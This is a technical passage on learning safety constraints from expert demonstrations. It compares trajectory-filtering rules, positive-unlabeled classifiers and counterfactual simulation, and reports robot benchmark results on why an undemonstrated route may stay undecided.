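The cylinder test may also have used some misleading trajectories. To allow for imperfect experts, Peng and Billard keep a trajectory only if its reward, multiplied by $1-\delta$, is at least the demonstration's. Multiplying by $1-\delta$ makes the test stricter when rewards are positive. But here the reward was minus the path length and $\delta$ was 0.03, so the published formula admits paths up to 3 percent longer than the expert's, and these may be safe.

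*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes an alternative to the distance rule. It also keeps only high-reward trajectories, but it trains a classifier to separate their states from the demonstrated ones and then adjusts the classifier's threshold. Peng and Billard chose a distance rule partly because many methods for unlabelled data assume that the expert and the policy visit safe states in similar proportions. That assumption may fail when the expert avoids an obstacle and the policy drives through it.

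Yang and Sibai look for states that a known controller that ignores safety would visit but the expert does not, instead of labeling the edge of the data as unsafe, as some other methods do. The resulting safety filter let a simple robot reach its goal in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 86.2 percent for a filter trained on the true labels. For the quadrotor, the figures were 77.2 and 98.0 percent. On the pendulum and the car, the two filters differed by at most 2 percentage points.

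This evidence depends on the controller's route. In the robot test, the start and goal lay on opposite sides of the obstacle, so the controller usually headed straight for the obstacle. On the four routes, the learner would come to forbid whichever of C or D the controller took.

### Why route D remains undecided

On the four routes, Counterfactual KKT would compare a simulated trip along each alternative with the expert's trip along B. A earns 1 point more, so it becomes a counterfactual. C and D each earn 4 points less, so the learner discards them. These decisions hold as long as the model underestimates A's advantage by less than 1 point and overestimates the values of C and D by less than 4 points each.

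Even a perfect model would show only where D leads and its reward, not whether a rule forbids D. The network $\hat c$ must still produce an output for D, which depends on how it extrapolates from A and B. The learner may forbid D if D resembles A, but if C resembles A more closely than D does, the learner may forbid C and permit D.

The robot tests mostly avoid this situation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first ant and the walker have a limit on forward speed, which the reward directly encourages. The reward is less directly linked to the second ant's joint speeds and the hopper's foot angle, and the learned constraint was worst at ranking states for these two robots. Given one safe and one forbidden state, it scored the forbidden one higher 62 percent of the time for the second ant and 60 percent for the hopper, compared with 83 percent for the first ant and 50 percent expected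 by chance. But an indirect link does not always prevent learning. The half-cheetah's reward affects its position only through its speed, and the learned constraint still ranked the states correctly 99 percent of the time.

A separate problem arises when a forbidden shortcut leads to reward only after, say, 60 steps. A 24-step simulation ends before then, so it has to rely on the estimate of future reward. That estimate comes from states the expert visited, and may be wrong for states in the middle of the shortcut.

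A new task could make D informative, as in the multi-task game. If C were worth 12 points and D 13, a simulated switch from C to D would gain 1 point and count as evidence against D. But the model would have to predict that gain correctly without any recordings of D to learn from.
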